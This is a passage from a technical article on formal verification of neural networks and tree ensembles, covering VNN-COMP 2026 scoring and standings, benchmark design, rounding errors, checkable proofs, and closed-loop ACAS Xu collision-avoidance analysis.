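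Running all 13 tools in the contest for the full time on every instance would have taken about 1,900 machine-hours. To save money, the organisers have published their evaluation platform so that teams can test their tools on their own servers using the same procedure.

### How points become a ranking

A correct verdict earns 10 points, whether the property holds or not, and an incorrect one costs 150. Timeouts, crashes and "unknown" earn nothing. With $c$ correct and $w$ incorrect verdicts, a tool's points $P$ and its score $S$ on a benchmark are

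$$P = 10c - 150w, \qquad S = 100 \cdot \frac{\max(0, P)}{P_{\text{best}}},$$

where $P_{\text{best}}$ is the highest number of points that any tool earned on that benchmark. The overall score is the sum over all benchmarks.

On ACAS Xu, three tools solved all 186 instances and earned 1,860 points. NeuralSAT solved 183 without an error, for 1,830 points and a score of 98.4. The tool nnenum also solved 183, but got one wrong:

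$$P = 10 \cdot 183 - 150 \cdot 1 = 1680, \qquad S = 100 \cdot \frac{1680}{1860} \approx 90.3.$$

One wrong answer cancels 15 correct ones, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if more than 15 in 16 of its guesses are right. A wrong "holds" verdict usually goes unnoticed, and therefore unpenalized, unless another entrant finds a counterexample.

Verifiers have received no points for speed since 2024, when the organisers dropped a time bonus. On the first ACAS Xu instance, nnenum took about one second and NNV took 98 seconds, but both received 10 points.

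The table shows the final standings for 2026. The last two columns cover the regular track, and the errors include violations reported without a valid counterexample.

| Place | Tool | Regular track | Extended track | Instances solved | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 600.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 574.0 | 3,108 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 478.0 | 2,679 | 0 |
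| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | – | 2,637 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1149.5 | 271.3 | 1,991 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1055.5 | 158.0 | 1,776 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1000.5 | – | 2,048 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 178.0 | 1,677 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | – | 1,551 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | – | 1,558 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | – | 1,378 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | – | 559 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | – | 254 | 955 |

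Vibecheck came second even though its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. It combines established techniques, including bound propagation, star sets and a mixed-integer solver, with a branch-and-bound search on the GPU. It made no errors in the regular track, while nnenum, an older tool from the same laboratory, came eleventh. Vibecheck's developers could test it against years of public benchmarks, so the result does not show how well it would handle unfamiliar queries.

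### What the totals hide

Tools that can handle many kinds of network have an advantage in total score. Bright, from the University of Kent, solved more instances than NNV but finished two places lower, because it entered 11 benchmarks and NNV entered 19. Bright averaged 91 points per benchmark, compared with about 60 for NNV. Bright may be the better choice for an ordinary ReLU network that it supports.

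NeuralSAT lost third place to PyRAT because of errors on two benchmarks. It solved 963 of the 1,080 safeNLP instances, but 86 errors brought its points there to −3,270 and its score to zero. Eight errors also reduced its score to zero on SoundnessBench, a set with hidden counterexamples. If NeuralSAT had answered "unknown" in all 94 cases, it would have scored about 1,866 overall, more than PyRAT.

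Once a tool's points on a benchmark fall below zero, further errors on that benchmark do not lower its score. Agate ended safeNLP with −97,530 points, mainly because of its faulty counterexamples, and received the same score as NeuralSAT.

The weight of a single instance also varies between benchmarks. Cersyve has only 12 instances, so each is worth 8.3 points of the final score, while each safeNLP instance is worth 0.09. On Traffic Signs Recognition, α,β-CROWN solved 36 instances and Vibecheck solved 22. That difference of 14 instances accounts for 38.9 points, more than half of the 65.4-point gap between the two tools' overall scores.

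One tool's results can change the other tools' scores. On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and therefore scored 61.5. Without ACT, α,β-CROWN would have scored 100. The benchmark's proposers had removed images with known counterexamples, so other tools had little chance of refuting ACT if any of its verdicts were wrong.

Rankings in the middle of the table can also depend on the scoring rules. When Kaulen and colleagues tried a second scoring scheme in 2025, NNV and nnenum swapped places.

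The contest is also run largely by people who compete in it. Six of the 2026 report's nine authors developed entrants, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, one of them with outside collaborators. The public result files and scripts are therefore important, because they let outsiders recalculate the scores.

### Can a benchmark still separate the tools?

The top two tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, both solved every instance in ten of the 24 regular benchmarks. They also tied on three others, so 13 benchmarks did not distinguish between them.

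SuperSimple, which never splits a query, helps identify benchmarks that have become too easy. If it solves almost every instance, more advanced verifiers can solve only a few more. The table shows the share of instances that four tools solved on seven benchmarks.

| Benchmark | SuperSimple | PyRAT | Vibecheck | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalBeWare | 99.3% | 97.3% | 98.7% | 100% |
| CORA | 81.7% | 83.3% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
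| ACAS Xu | 49.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ReluSplitter | 43.3% | 78.3% | 100% | 100% |
| LinearizeNN | 25.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Challenging Certified Training | 18.3% | 26.7% | 55.0% | 63.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 16.5% | 59.5% | 79.0% | 80.0% |

MalBeWare, a set of malware classifiers, is nearly useless for ranking, since SuperSimple solved 149 of its 150 instances. The CORA benchmark, from the team that develops the CORA tool, has a similar problem. Although no tool solved more than 84.4% of it, SuperSimple came within five instances of the best result, and the benchmark's average time limit is only 30 seconds. LinearizeNN can still show whether a tool goes beyond simple bounds, but it no longer separates the stronger tools.

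For CIFAR-100, a set of image classifiers with 100 classes, the α,β-CROWN team removed the images that basic linear bounds could verify. SuperSimple then proved none of the remaining properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. But SuperSimple found all 33 violations that the best tools found, so the filter made only the proofs harder. Filtering also defines difficulty by one method, since it removes instances that are easy for linear bounds even if they would be hard for a tool based on star sets.

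**Making old instances harder.** Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University proposed ReluSplitter, the benchmark of rewritten networks mentioned earlier. A simple identity shows how such a rewriting can work, although their own construction may differ:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(z-2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2-z)\big).$$

Suppose $z$ lies between 1 and 3 in the region to be verified. The ReLU on the left is always active, so its output is exactly $z$. On the right, both inner ReLUs switch at $z = 2$ and need approximations. Linear bounds with a lower slope of 1/2 put the result between $z - 0.5$ and $z + 0.5$. The verifier must use this looser range, compute tighter bounds or split the query.

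The 2026 set contains 120 instances based on ACAS Xu and three image benchmarks. It includes some original networks as well as rewritten ones, and the rewritten ones have three times the time limit. The set distinguished the mid-ranked tools well, with NeuralSAT and ACT at 90%, Bright at 68.3% and NNV at 47.5%, but it could not separate the top two, which solved every instance. The rewritten networks are unlike those that people normally train, so developers could make a tool undo the rewriting without improving it on ordinary queries.

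**Choosing instances by running time.** Challenging Certified Training uses six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify. Its proposer, Konstantin Kaulen, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per model with a limit of 1,000 seconds. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out, about 5%. For each model, he then selected ten instances:

- two that took up to 10 seconds
- two that took 10 to 100 seconds
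- three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds
- three that timed out

This selection gave the top tools instances of widely varying difficulty. In the contest, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 instances, Vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. α,β-CROWN came first even though the selection probably worked against it, since 18 instances were deliberately included because it had failed on them. SuperSimple again found as many violations as the best tools, 11, but completed no proofs.

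### Tuning to known benchmarks

Developers can adapt their tools to benchmarks they have already seen. NNV's team says it tailors its approach to each benchmark, while NeuralSAT's team says its tool needs no tuning. Many of the 2026 benchmarks date from 2022 to 2024, so returning teams had years to adjust. A contest score may therefore overstate how well a tool would perform for someone who downloads it and runs it on a new network.

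König and colleagues, mostly at Leiden University, collected 79 image classifiers from earlier research, 41 for handwritten digits (MNIST) and 38 for small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They ran eight verifiers with default settings and checked local robustness on 100 images per network. Each query had a one-hour time limit, and the experiments took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

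The study dates from January 2024, so it provides little evidence of how current versions rank. Its results differed greatly between the two datasets. The table covers the five verifiers that did not use a GPU, on the 25 ReLU networks for each dataset.

| Verifier | MNIST, solved out of 2,500 | CIFAR-10, solved out of 2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 1,799 | 841 |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 76 |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 400 |
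| Neurify | 871 | 915 |
| BaBSB | 358 | 307 |
| At least one of the five | 1,913 | 972 |

Neurify moved from fourth place on MNIST to first on CIFAR-10, while nnenum fell from second to last. One reason may be that MNIST mainly tested proofs, since 91% of its solved properties held, while CIFAR-10 mainly tested the search for counterexamples, since 97% of its solved properties were violated.

The totals also don't show whether the tools solved the same instances. König and colleagues measured this with the marginal contribution of a verifier $v$ to a set of verifiers $V$:

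$$MC_v(V) = s(V) - s(V \setminus \{v\}),$$

where $s(V)$ is the number of instances that at least one member of $V$ solves. Suppose tools A and B solve the same ten instances, and tool C solves two others. A and B each have a marginal contribution of zero, because either can replace the other, while C has a contribution of 2. The Shapley value corrects for this overlap by averaging a tool's contribution over every order in which the tools could join the set. It gives A and B 5 each and C 2.

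On MNIST, Neurify solved fewer than half as many instances as VeriNet but had a higher marginal contribution. Running several verifiers side by side can therefore be better than relying on the one that solves the most instances. Verifiers that used a GPU did not always outperform those that didn't. On 600 MNIST queries for networks with the smooth tanh activation function, VeriNet solved 556 without a GPU, while the GPU verifiers solved 319 between them.

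The study shows that rankings depend on the networks and properties, but it doesn't measure the effect of tuning. That would have required running each tool on the same instances with both default and tuned settings. The study also limited the non-GPU tools to one core and 3 GB of memory per query, which may have hurt some tools more than others.

Ladner and colleagues want to reduce tuning in future contests and to introduce benchmarks that track progress from year to year. These aims may conflict, because comparing years requires stable benchmarks, which give developers more time to tune. Drawing new instances from the same source each year could help with both. SuperSimple, which solved 46% of the regular-track instances without a GPU, gives a rough idea of what a non-expert can achieve with simple methods.

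### Fair comparisons of tree verifiers

In 2021, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani wrote that there was no well-established competition for the formal verification of machine learning models. VNN-COMP has since become one for neural networks. For tree ensembles, VoTE, Silva and Veritas were each compared with other tools by their own developers, so the results depended heavily on how carefully those developers set up the tests.

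Unlike the entrants in VNN-COMP, Silva and VoTE read different file formats. To give both tools the same models, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani had to convert Silva's files, and a mistake there could have changed the results. They therefore converted each model $F$ to VoTE's format and back again, and checked that nothing had changed:

$$F = conv^{-1}(conv(F)).$$

For example, if the converter rounded a threshold of 0.123456789 to 0.123457, the model that came back would differ from the original. All the models passed.

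This check can miss an error that both conversions share. If the first conversion swaps the left and right branches of every comparison and the second swaps them back, the file ends up unchanged, but VoTE receives the wrong model. A tool may also read a correct file differently, for example by sending an input exactly equal to a threshold down the other branch. Running both versions on the same inputs, including some exactly at the thresholds, would help catch such errors.

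The two tools also measured their own running times differently, so Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani used one external program to record elapsed time and peak memory for both.

Memory is worth measuring separately because it limits how many queries a machine can process at once. Silva needed about 51 GB for the random forest with 75 trees. The test machines had 32 cores and up to 384 GiB of memory, enough for about eight copies of Silva. Running one copy on every core would have required about 1.6 TB.

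VoTE used a total of 104 MB across all 32 cores and finished 26.5 times faster than on one core. If every copy of Silva needed its peak memory at the same time, VoTE's lead would grow from 1.2 times on a single core to about four times on such a machine. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani did not test this, because they left Silva out of the parallel experiments due to its memory use.

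## Checking that the verdicts are right

Running the model once is enough to check a claimed violation, but checking a claimed proof requires solving the query again with another verifier, which may take just as long.

Two verifiers can also be wrong in the same way. α,β-CROWN and SuperSimple both compute linear bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, so a bug in that library could cause both tools to produce the same false proof.

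Some "holds" verdicts aren't meant as proofs. SobolBox bases its "holds" verdicts on sampling, as the first section explained. NNV and n2v can also use conformal prediction, a statistical method that scales to larger networks but gives only a probabilistic guarantee. The contest's result tables don't separate these verdicts from proofs.

### How the contest checks a counterexample

When tools disagree, the VNN-COMP organisers require the tool that claims a violation to prove it with a counterexample. They ignore any output values in the counterexample file and run the network on the reported input themselves. Kaulen and colleagues describe the same procedure for 2025.

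Because computers round, earlier contests also accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a controller must brake with a force of at least 0.5 at every distance from 0 to 20 metres, and that it computes

$$f(d) = 0.502 - 40\,\mathrm{ReLU}(d - 20).$$

The force is 0.502 over the whole range, so the property holds. At 20.0001 metres, just outside that range, the force is 0.498. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on the input, the organisers would have accepted that distance as a counterexample. They would also have accepted another tool's proof that the property holds, so both verdicts would have earned full points.

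In 2026 the reported input had to meet the specification exactly. The organisers then computed the outputs with one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and there were three possible results:

- If the outputs violated the property exactly, the tool earned its points, and any tool that had reported a proof received a penalty.
- If the outputs missed a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still earned full points, but its counterexample didn't count against anyone else's proof.
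- Otherwise, the tool received a penalty.

Under these rules, a counterexample at 20.0001 metres fails because the distance is outside the permitted range. But contradictory verdicts can still both earn points. For example, if the controller always brakes with a force of 0.50005, the property holds, but every permitted distance is a near miss that the rules accept as a counterexample. This may have happened on the cruise control benchmark, where the tools' verdicts were inconsistent.

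The allowance of 0.0001 is the same for every benchmark, so it matters much more for a network whose outputs differ by thousandths than for one whose outputs are in the hundreds.

ONNX Runtime also rounds, so its result isn't exact either. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the version makes borderline decisions reproducible but still dependent on the software. The check also ran on the processor of the machine each team had chosen, so the same borderline counterexample could in principle pass for one team and fail for another.

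### What the errors of 2026 were

The error counts in the final standings combine incorrect verdicts with violations reported without a valid counterexample. We can separate some of these using the other tools' verdicts. If other tools proved the property, the error was almost certainly a false claim of violation. If the property has a confirmed counterexample, the tool either reported a false proof or claimed a violation but supplied an invalid counterexample.

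| Tool | Errors | Where they occurred | Likely kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, with 661 on safeNLP | Mostly real violations with unusable counterexamples |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP 86, SoundnessBench 8 | Unclear |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP 54, MalBeWare 2, ACAS Xu 1, Cersyve 1 | Unclear |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU | Unclear |
| ACT | 10 | Distribution shift 7, ACAS Xu 3 | False violations on ACAS Xu; the rest unclear |
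| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN | Probably false "holds" verdicts |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU | Unclear |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench | A rejected counterexample |

The bug in Agate's counterexample output can explain most of its errors. For example, Agate had errors on 46 of the 47 violated properties in ACAS Xu and on all 17 in the Collins benchmark. But it also had 18 errors on cGAN, where at most 13 properties are violated, and 15 on ml4acopf, where at most seven are. Across these two benchmarks and NN4Sys, at least 14 of the violations Agate reported contradict proofs by α,β-CROWN. The output bug alone can't explain those 14 unless the proofs are wrong.

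ACT's three errors on ACAS Xu were on properties 5, 9 and 10, which several other tools proved. Its seven errors on the distribution-shift benchmark, which tests a digit classifier on distorted images, were all on violated properties, so they could be of either kind.

α,β-CROWN's only error was on a query for which no tool had an accepted verdict. Nobody could have refuted a proof there, so the tool must have reported a violation with an invalid counterexample. The property may still be violated.

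The individual verdicts also confirm that Reluplex's count of 35 violations of ACAS Xu property 2 was too high. In 2026, five tools proved the property on $N_{3,3}$ and six on $N_{4,2}$, which leaves at most 34 violations among the original 36 networks. Property 2 fails on 39 of the full set of 45 networks.

None of these counts shows for certain that a tool issued a false proof, but some false proofs may have gone unnoticed. The vision transformer benchmark may not reveal unsound tools, its developers warn, because of their filtering. In the CIFAR-100 benchmark, the same team kept some violated properties, about 18% of the total, so that false proofs could be exposed.

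ACT also looks for such faults itself by running the network on sample inputs and checking that the outputs lie within the bounds it has computed. If the computed upper bound is 1.2 and a sample returns 1.3, the bound is wrong. A bound can pass this test and still be wrong at an unsampled input.

### Benchmarks with known answers

Another way to test a verifier is to give it queries whose answers are known in advance. SAT ReLU, proposed by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, contains 100 such queries. Manino generated random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable and half not, and turned each into a network. The formulas have 2 to 100 variables and up to five times as many clauses as variables.

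Each network has one hidden layer and two outputs. The output $y_1$ tests whether all the clauses are true, and $y_2$ tests whether every input is exactly 0 or 1. The following formulas fit Manino's description, although his own may differ in detail. For $c$ clauses with literals $q_{k1}, q_{k2}, q_{k3}$ and $v$ variables,

$$y_1 = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{c} \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - q_{k1} - q_{k2} - q_{k3}),$$

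$$y_2 = \sum_{i=1}^{v} \big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i - 1)\big].$$

A counterexample needs $y_1 \ge 1$ and $y_2 \le 0$. Without the condition on $y_2$, setting every variable to 0.5 would give a counterexample even for an unsatisfiable formula, because the three literals in each clause would add up to 1.5 and $y_1$ would be 1. The condition rules this input out because each variable at 0.5 adds 0.5 to $y_2$. Only inputs of 0 and 1 leave $y_2$ at zero, so a counterexample exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

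A small rounding error can make a verifier miss these counterexamples. In the formulas above, $y_1$ cannot exceed 1 and $y_2$ cannot fall below 0, so every counterexample lies exactly on both limits. If a verifier's lower bound on $y_2$ were 0.0000001 instead of 0, it would report a false proof that no counterexample exists.

Four tools (α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright) solved all 100 queries. CORA proved all 50 properties that hold and found 49 of the 50 violations, but made an error on the other one. SuperSimple's 14 errors were also all on violated properties. Either rounded bounds or invalid counterexamples could have caused these errors. NNV, n2v and ACT each found all 50 violations but completed only one proof between them.

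SoundnessBench tests whether a verifier overlooks counterexamples that are hard to find. The α,β-CROWN team developed it from a 2024 paper by Xingjian Zhou and colleagues about testing verifiers with hidden counterexamples. One way to hide a counterexample is to train a network to give a wrong answer at one chosen input and to resist gradient attacks everywhere else in the region. An attack then misses the counterexample, and the property appears to hold.

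The 2026 version has 60 queries on two image-sized networks that use only common operations, so an unsupported layer is unlikely to explain a tool's error. The table shows the results.

| Tool | Reported as holding | Violations found | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
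| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |

SuperSimple's gradient search found none of the violations, so they are hard to find with at least that attack. CORA also missed every violation. Neither tool made an error, because both returned no definite verdict on those queries, as a sound verifier should when it can't find a counterexample.

NeuralSAT made all eight of its errors on properties with a confirmed violation. If it reported that these properties hold, the errors are the kind the benchmark was designed to reveal. But it may instead have reported the violations and supplied invalid counterexamples. We would need its original answers to tell which happened.

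The organisers did not use the known answers for scoring in 2026, though they plan to explore doing so. They could then penalise a false proof even if every entrant missed the counterexample.

### When rounding breaks a proof

The SoftSign example in the first section showed that rounding can break a proof that is correct for the formula. Computers round floating-point numbers after each operation, so even the order of operations can change the result. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic,

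$$(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001, \qquad 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6.$$

Because of rounding, a computed sum can depend on the order of addition, so a requirement that it be at most 0.6 can hold for one order and fail for another. A network adds up thousands of products, and an ONNX file doesn't specify the order in which to add them. Libraries also compute the same convolution in different ways. According to Manino and colleagues, the resulting differences are large enough to invalidate many of the proofs produced by network verifiers.

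NeuroCodeBench 2.0 tests whether existing tools can verify actual neural network code. It contains 912 small C programs, ranging from single activation functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each file includes the code, the libraries it needs and the property to check.

Manino and colleagues made sure they knew the correct verdict for each program. For some programs, including layers and networks built from 3-SAT formulas, the verdict follows from how the program was constructed. For mathematical and activation functions, they tested every possible input, which is feasible because a function of one 32-bit number has only about 4.3 billion inputs.

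They then tested eight software verifiers, which check ordinary computer programs and model floating-point arithmetic. On average, these tools gave correct verdicts on 11% of the programs and incorrect ones on 3%, so about one in five of their verdicts was wrong. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

The mathematical library was one possible cause, because the C standard leaves the exact values of functions such as tanh to each implementation. Manino and colleagues supplied explicit code for these functions and repeated the tests, but the results improved only slightly.

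The tools improve when developers have suitable tests. Most tools got much better at this kind of code between 2023 and 2024, after the release of the first NeuroCodeBench. The second version, which was added to SV-COMP, the main yearly contest for software verifiers, in the 2026 edition, has had a smaller effect so far.

The eight tools in this study are not VNN-COMP entrants, so the results don't measure how often α,β-CROWN or PyRAT is wrong. They show that we can't yet solve the problem by giving a network's code to a general software verifier.

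A network verifier can reduce the risk from rounding errors in its own arithmetic by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that these errors never make a bound too tight. PyRAT's developers say it is sound for floating-point numbers, but their 2026 description limits this claim to runs on a CPU. PyRAT competed on a machine without a GPU in 2025 and with one in 2026, so some of its recent verdicts may lack that guarantee.

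A large margin also helps. The milder braking controller from the first section never brakes with a force below 0.82, although the requirement is only 0.5. With 32-bit numbers, rounding would change its force by at most a few hundred-thousandths, so the proof still applies to the program. Verifiers could make such arguments easier by reporting the proved margin along with the verdict.

### Rounding in tree ensembles

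Tree ensembles avoid most of these problems because a tree only compares numbers, and a comparison involves no rounding. However, the inputs and thresholds must be stored in the same format. The 32-bit version of 0.1 is slightly larger than the 64-bit version, so if a program stores an input of 0.1 in 32 bits and a threshold of 0.1 in 64 bits, the test $x \le 0.1$ fails and the input goes down the wrong branch.

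Adding the leaf values does involve rounding. If three trees return 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the ensemble's output depends on the order of addition, as in the example above.

A verifier can account for rounding in a tree ensemble exactly by adding the leaf values in the same order and number format as the program. Its quick bounds also remain sound, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so replacing each tree's leaf value with the largest reachable one can't make the rounded sum smaller. Network verifiers have no equally simple method, because the weights have mixed signs and the inputs vary continuously.

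Softmax, the final step of a classifier, can bring the problem back because it uses exponentials, whose last digits depend on the library that computes them. Comparing the scores before softmax avoids this, but requirements on the probabilities still need an allowance for error.

### Proofs that another program can check

Instead of trusting a verifier, we could require it to write down its proof in a form that a much simpler program can check. To see how this works, we can return to the network from the section on verifiers,

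$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1),$$

with both inputs between 0 and 1 and an output that must not exceed 1.5. The proof uses the same split as before. Where $x_1 \ge x_2$, the output is $x_1 - x_2$, so a counterexample would need $x_1 - x_2 > 1.5$. But the input limits are

$$x_1 \le 1, \qquad -x_2 \le 0,$$

and adding them gives $x_1 - x_2 \le 1$, which is a contradiction. The other case is the same with the inputs exchanged.

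The proof file needs to contain only the split and, for each case, the number by which to multiply each inequality before adding them (here, 1 and 1). The checker confirms that the cases cover every input and that the multiplied inequalities in each case add up to a contradiction. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found these multipliers. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. If the checker uses exact fractions, it will reject any proof that rounding errors in the verifier have made invalid.

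The main drawback is the size of the proof, because every case needs its own set of multipliers. Reluplex made about three million splits on the ACAS Xu queries it finished in 2017, which would leave about as many cases. At a thousand multipliers per case and eight bytes each, the proofs would take up about 24 GB. This is a rough estimate, and many multipliers would be zero and need no space. Better bounds also reduce the number of cases, though the proof must then justify the bounds too. Checking with exact fractions is also slower than with ordinary arithmetic.

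Proofs for tree ensembles could be simpler. For the two small trees in the section on ensembles, a proof would list each tree's largest reachable leaf in each of the regions $x \le 3$ and $x > 3$. The checker would need only comparisons and additions.

VNN-COMP did not require proofs of this kind in 2026, and none of the 13 tool descriptions mentions producing them. Ladner and colleagues call such a requirement a longer-term goal and cite research on such proofs dating back to 2022, including a paper by NeuralSAT's developers. Even a checked proof would cover only the query as the verifier translated it, so if the verifier parsed the network file incorrectly, the checker would still accept a valid proof about the wrong network.

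## From a proved property to a safe system

A correct proof establishes only the stated property, and a system whose model satisfies that property can still crash. The braking property from the first section requires at least half force, but only within 20 metres of an obstacle. With the deceleration assumed earlier, a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 90 metres to stop. At that speed, a controller that starts braking only 20 metres from the obstacle satisfies the property but hits the obstacle, even if it brakes with full force.

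### What the ten properties leave out

The ten ACAS Xu properties have the same limitation. Each concerns one advisory, at one moment, in one region of the input space. None of them covers how the aircraft responds or what the system advises a second later. They also leave most situations unconstrained. For $N_{1,1}$, the network used when the aircraft are at the same altitude and the previous advisory was clear of conflict, properties 1 to 6 together cover less than 0.1% of the input space.

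Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani call the ten properties "mere sanity checks that ought to hold" and consider them insufficient for a complete safety argument. But their experiment shows why such checks are worth running. Their tree ensembles agreed with the networks on more than 95% of the test samples, yet VoTE found violations of properties 6, 7 and 9, even though the training data had been cleaned. Checking properties 6 and 9 took only about a second each.

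When a check fails, engineers get a specific input to investigate. A passed check can support one step of a safety argument, such as the claim that the system never reports "clear of conflict" when an intruder is 1,500 feet ahead and approaching fast. The rest of the argument has to connect such steps to the motion of the two aircraft.

### The closed-loop question

The ten properties are open-loop requirements, which concern a single decision. A closed-loop requirement covers the model and the system it controls over time. For ACAS Xu, it requires that two aircraft starting from any encounter in a given set never come too close. "Too close" usually means a near mid-air collision, a separation of less than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, which the studies below treat as a collision.

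Let $s_k$ be the state of both aircraft at step $k$, $a_k$ the advisory and $\tau_k$ the time until loss of vertical separation. The system evolves as

$$a_k = \arg\min N_{a_{k-1},\tau_k}(s_k), \qquad s_{k+1} = F(s_k, a_k),$$

where $F$ describes how the aircraft move. With $S_0$ as the set of initial states and $C$ as the set of collisions, the requirement is

$$s_0 \in S_0 \;\Rightarrow\; s_k \notin C \text{ for every } k.$$

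Each advisory also determines which network produces the next one, so a verifier must track which network is in use. If the aircraft stay at the same altitude, the system uses only five of the 45 networks, one for each previous advisory.

### Following a set of encounters forwards

Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the system can reach. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, applied it to ACAS Xu with the verifiers NNV and nnenum. NNV repeats these steps:

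1. Take a set of states and the current advisory, and compute where the aircraft can be two seconds later.
2. Check whether any of these states is a collision.
3. Convert the positions and headings into the five inputs of the networks, and rescale them.
4. Pass the resulting set through the network for the current advisory, and find every advisory that could have the lowest score.
5. Pair the set with each of these advisories, and return to step 1 for each pair.

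The pairing in step 5 leaves the verifier with far fewer sets to follow. In an example from Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, every set allows two advisories, and the verifier has 512 sets to follow after ten steps. It would have 781,250 if it combined every set with every advisory that was possible anywhere.

The computed sets are usually somewhat too large, and the excess carries over from each step to the next. Suppose a controller keeps a value $x$ near zero by adding $u = -x/2$ at every step. If $x$ starts between −1 and 1, its range halves at every step, to ±0.5 after the first and about ±0.001 after the tenth. A verifier that bounds $x$ and $u$ separately would add the ±0.5 range of $u$ to the ±1 range of $x$ and get ±1.5 after the first step, and about ±58 after the tenth.

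Star sets avoid much of this growth because they record how $u$ depends on $x$. They still accumulate errors from approximated ReLUs and from the curved paths of turning aircraft. In ACAS Xu, an oversized set can also make an advisory seem possible when the network would never issue it, and the verifier then has to analyze that extra branch. Splitting the initial set into smaller pieces reduces these errors, but each piece needs its own analysis.

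### Ten encounters at the same altitude

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues defined ten closed-loop properties, one for each of the encounters below. Distances are in feet and speeds in feet per second.

| Encounter | Where the intruder starts | Distance | Ownship speed | Intruder speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left abeam | 90° left | 43,736 | 954.6 | 1,050 |
| Intruder tail chase | Behind | 43,736 | 462.6 | 900 |
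| Right gaining | 135° right | 43,736 | 100 | 200 |
| Left gaining | 135° left | 43,736 | 204.9 | 600 |
| Left closing | 45° left | 43,736 | 362.3 | 300 |
| Right abeam | 90° right | 43,736 | 609.3 | 750 |
| Right isosceles | 67.5° right | 87,472 | 1,145.9 | 1,145 |
| Right closing | 45° right | 43,736 | 636.2 | 450 |
| Ownship tail chase | Ahead | 43,736 | 497.4 | 60 |
| Head-on | Ahead | 120,000 | 600 | 600 |

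Only one encounter is head-on, because aircraft flying in opposite directions normally keep at least 1,000 feet of vertical separation. The initial set lets the ownship start up to 5,000 feet to either side of its listed position and up to 200 feet ahead or behind. The speeds and initial headings are fixed, both aircraft stay at the same altitude, and the intruder flies straight.

Both nnenum and NNV proved that the ownship avoids a collision in all ten encounters. On average, nnenum took 172 seconds per encounter and NNV about 39 hours. This makes nnenum about 800 times as fast, less than the four orders of magnitude that Manzanas Lopez and colleagues mention in their conclusion. NNV divides the initial set in advance, while nnenum splits sets only where necessary. nnenum also uses a linear approximation based on simulations to convert to network inputs, so its result is a strict proof only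 if it also accounts for the approximation error.

Some of the advisories differed between the tools in two encounters. In 1,000 random simulations of the intruder tail chase, the ownship's sideways position also differed, by 243 feet on average and by up to 1,100 feet. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues suggest that the tools may solve the equations of motion differently or use slightly different aircraft models. The difference in position did not affect the verdicts because the aircraft stayed much more than 500 feet apart, but it could in a closer encounter.

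### Working backwards from a collision

The ten encounters cover a small part of what ACAS Xu is meant to handle. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to cover all speeds and directions by working backwards from collisions. They assumed perfect sensors, constant speeds for both aircraft, an ownship that follows every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flies straight.

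They also changed the system slightly by rounding positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. All states that round to the same values receive the same advisory, so running the network once covers all of them. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide all possible collisions into small sets. With positions rounded to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees, this gives 1,267,200 sets.
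2. For each set, compute where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Run the five networks that could have been in use on the rounded versions of these earlier states, and discard the states for which the network would have issued a different advisory.
4. Repeat from the remaining states. If none remain, the collision cannot happen. If the search reaches a state beyond 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, it has found a complete path to a collision.

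Step 2 introduces no approximation. While an aircraft turns at a constant rate $c$, its position and velocity follow linear equations:

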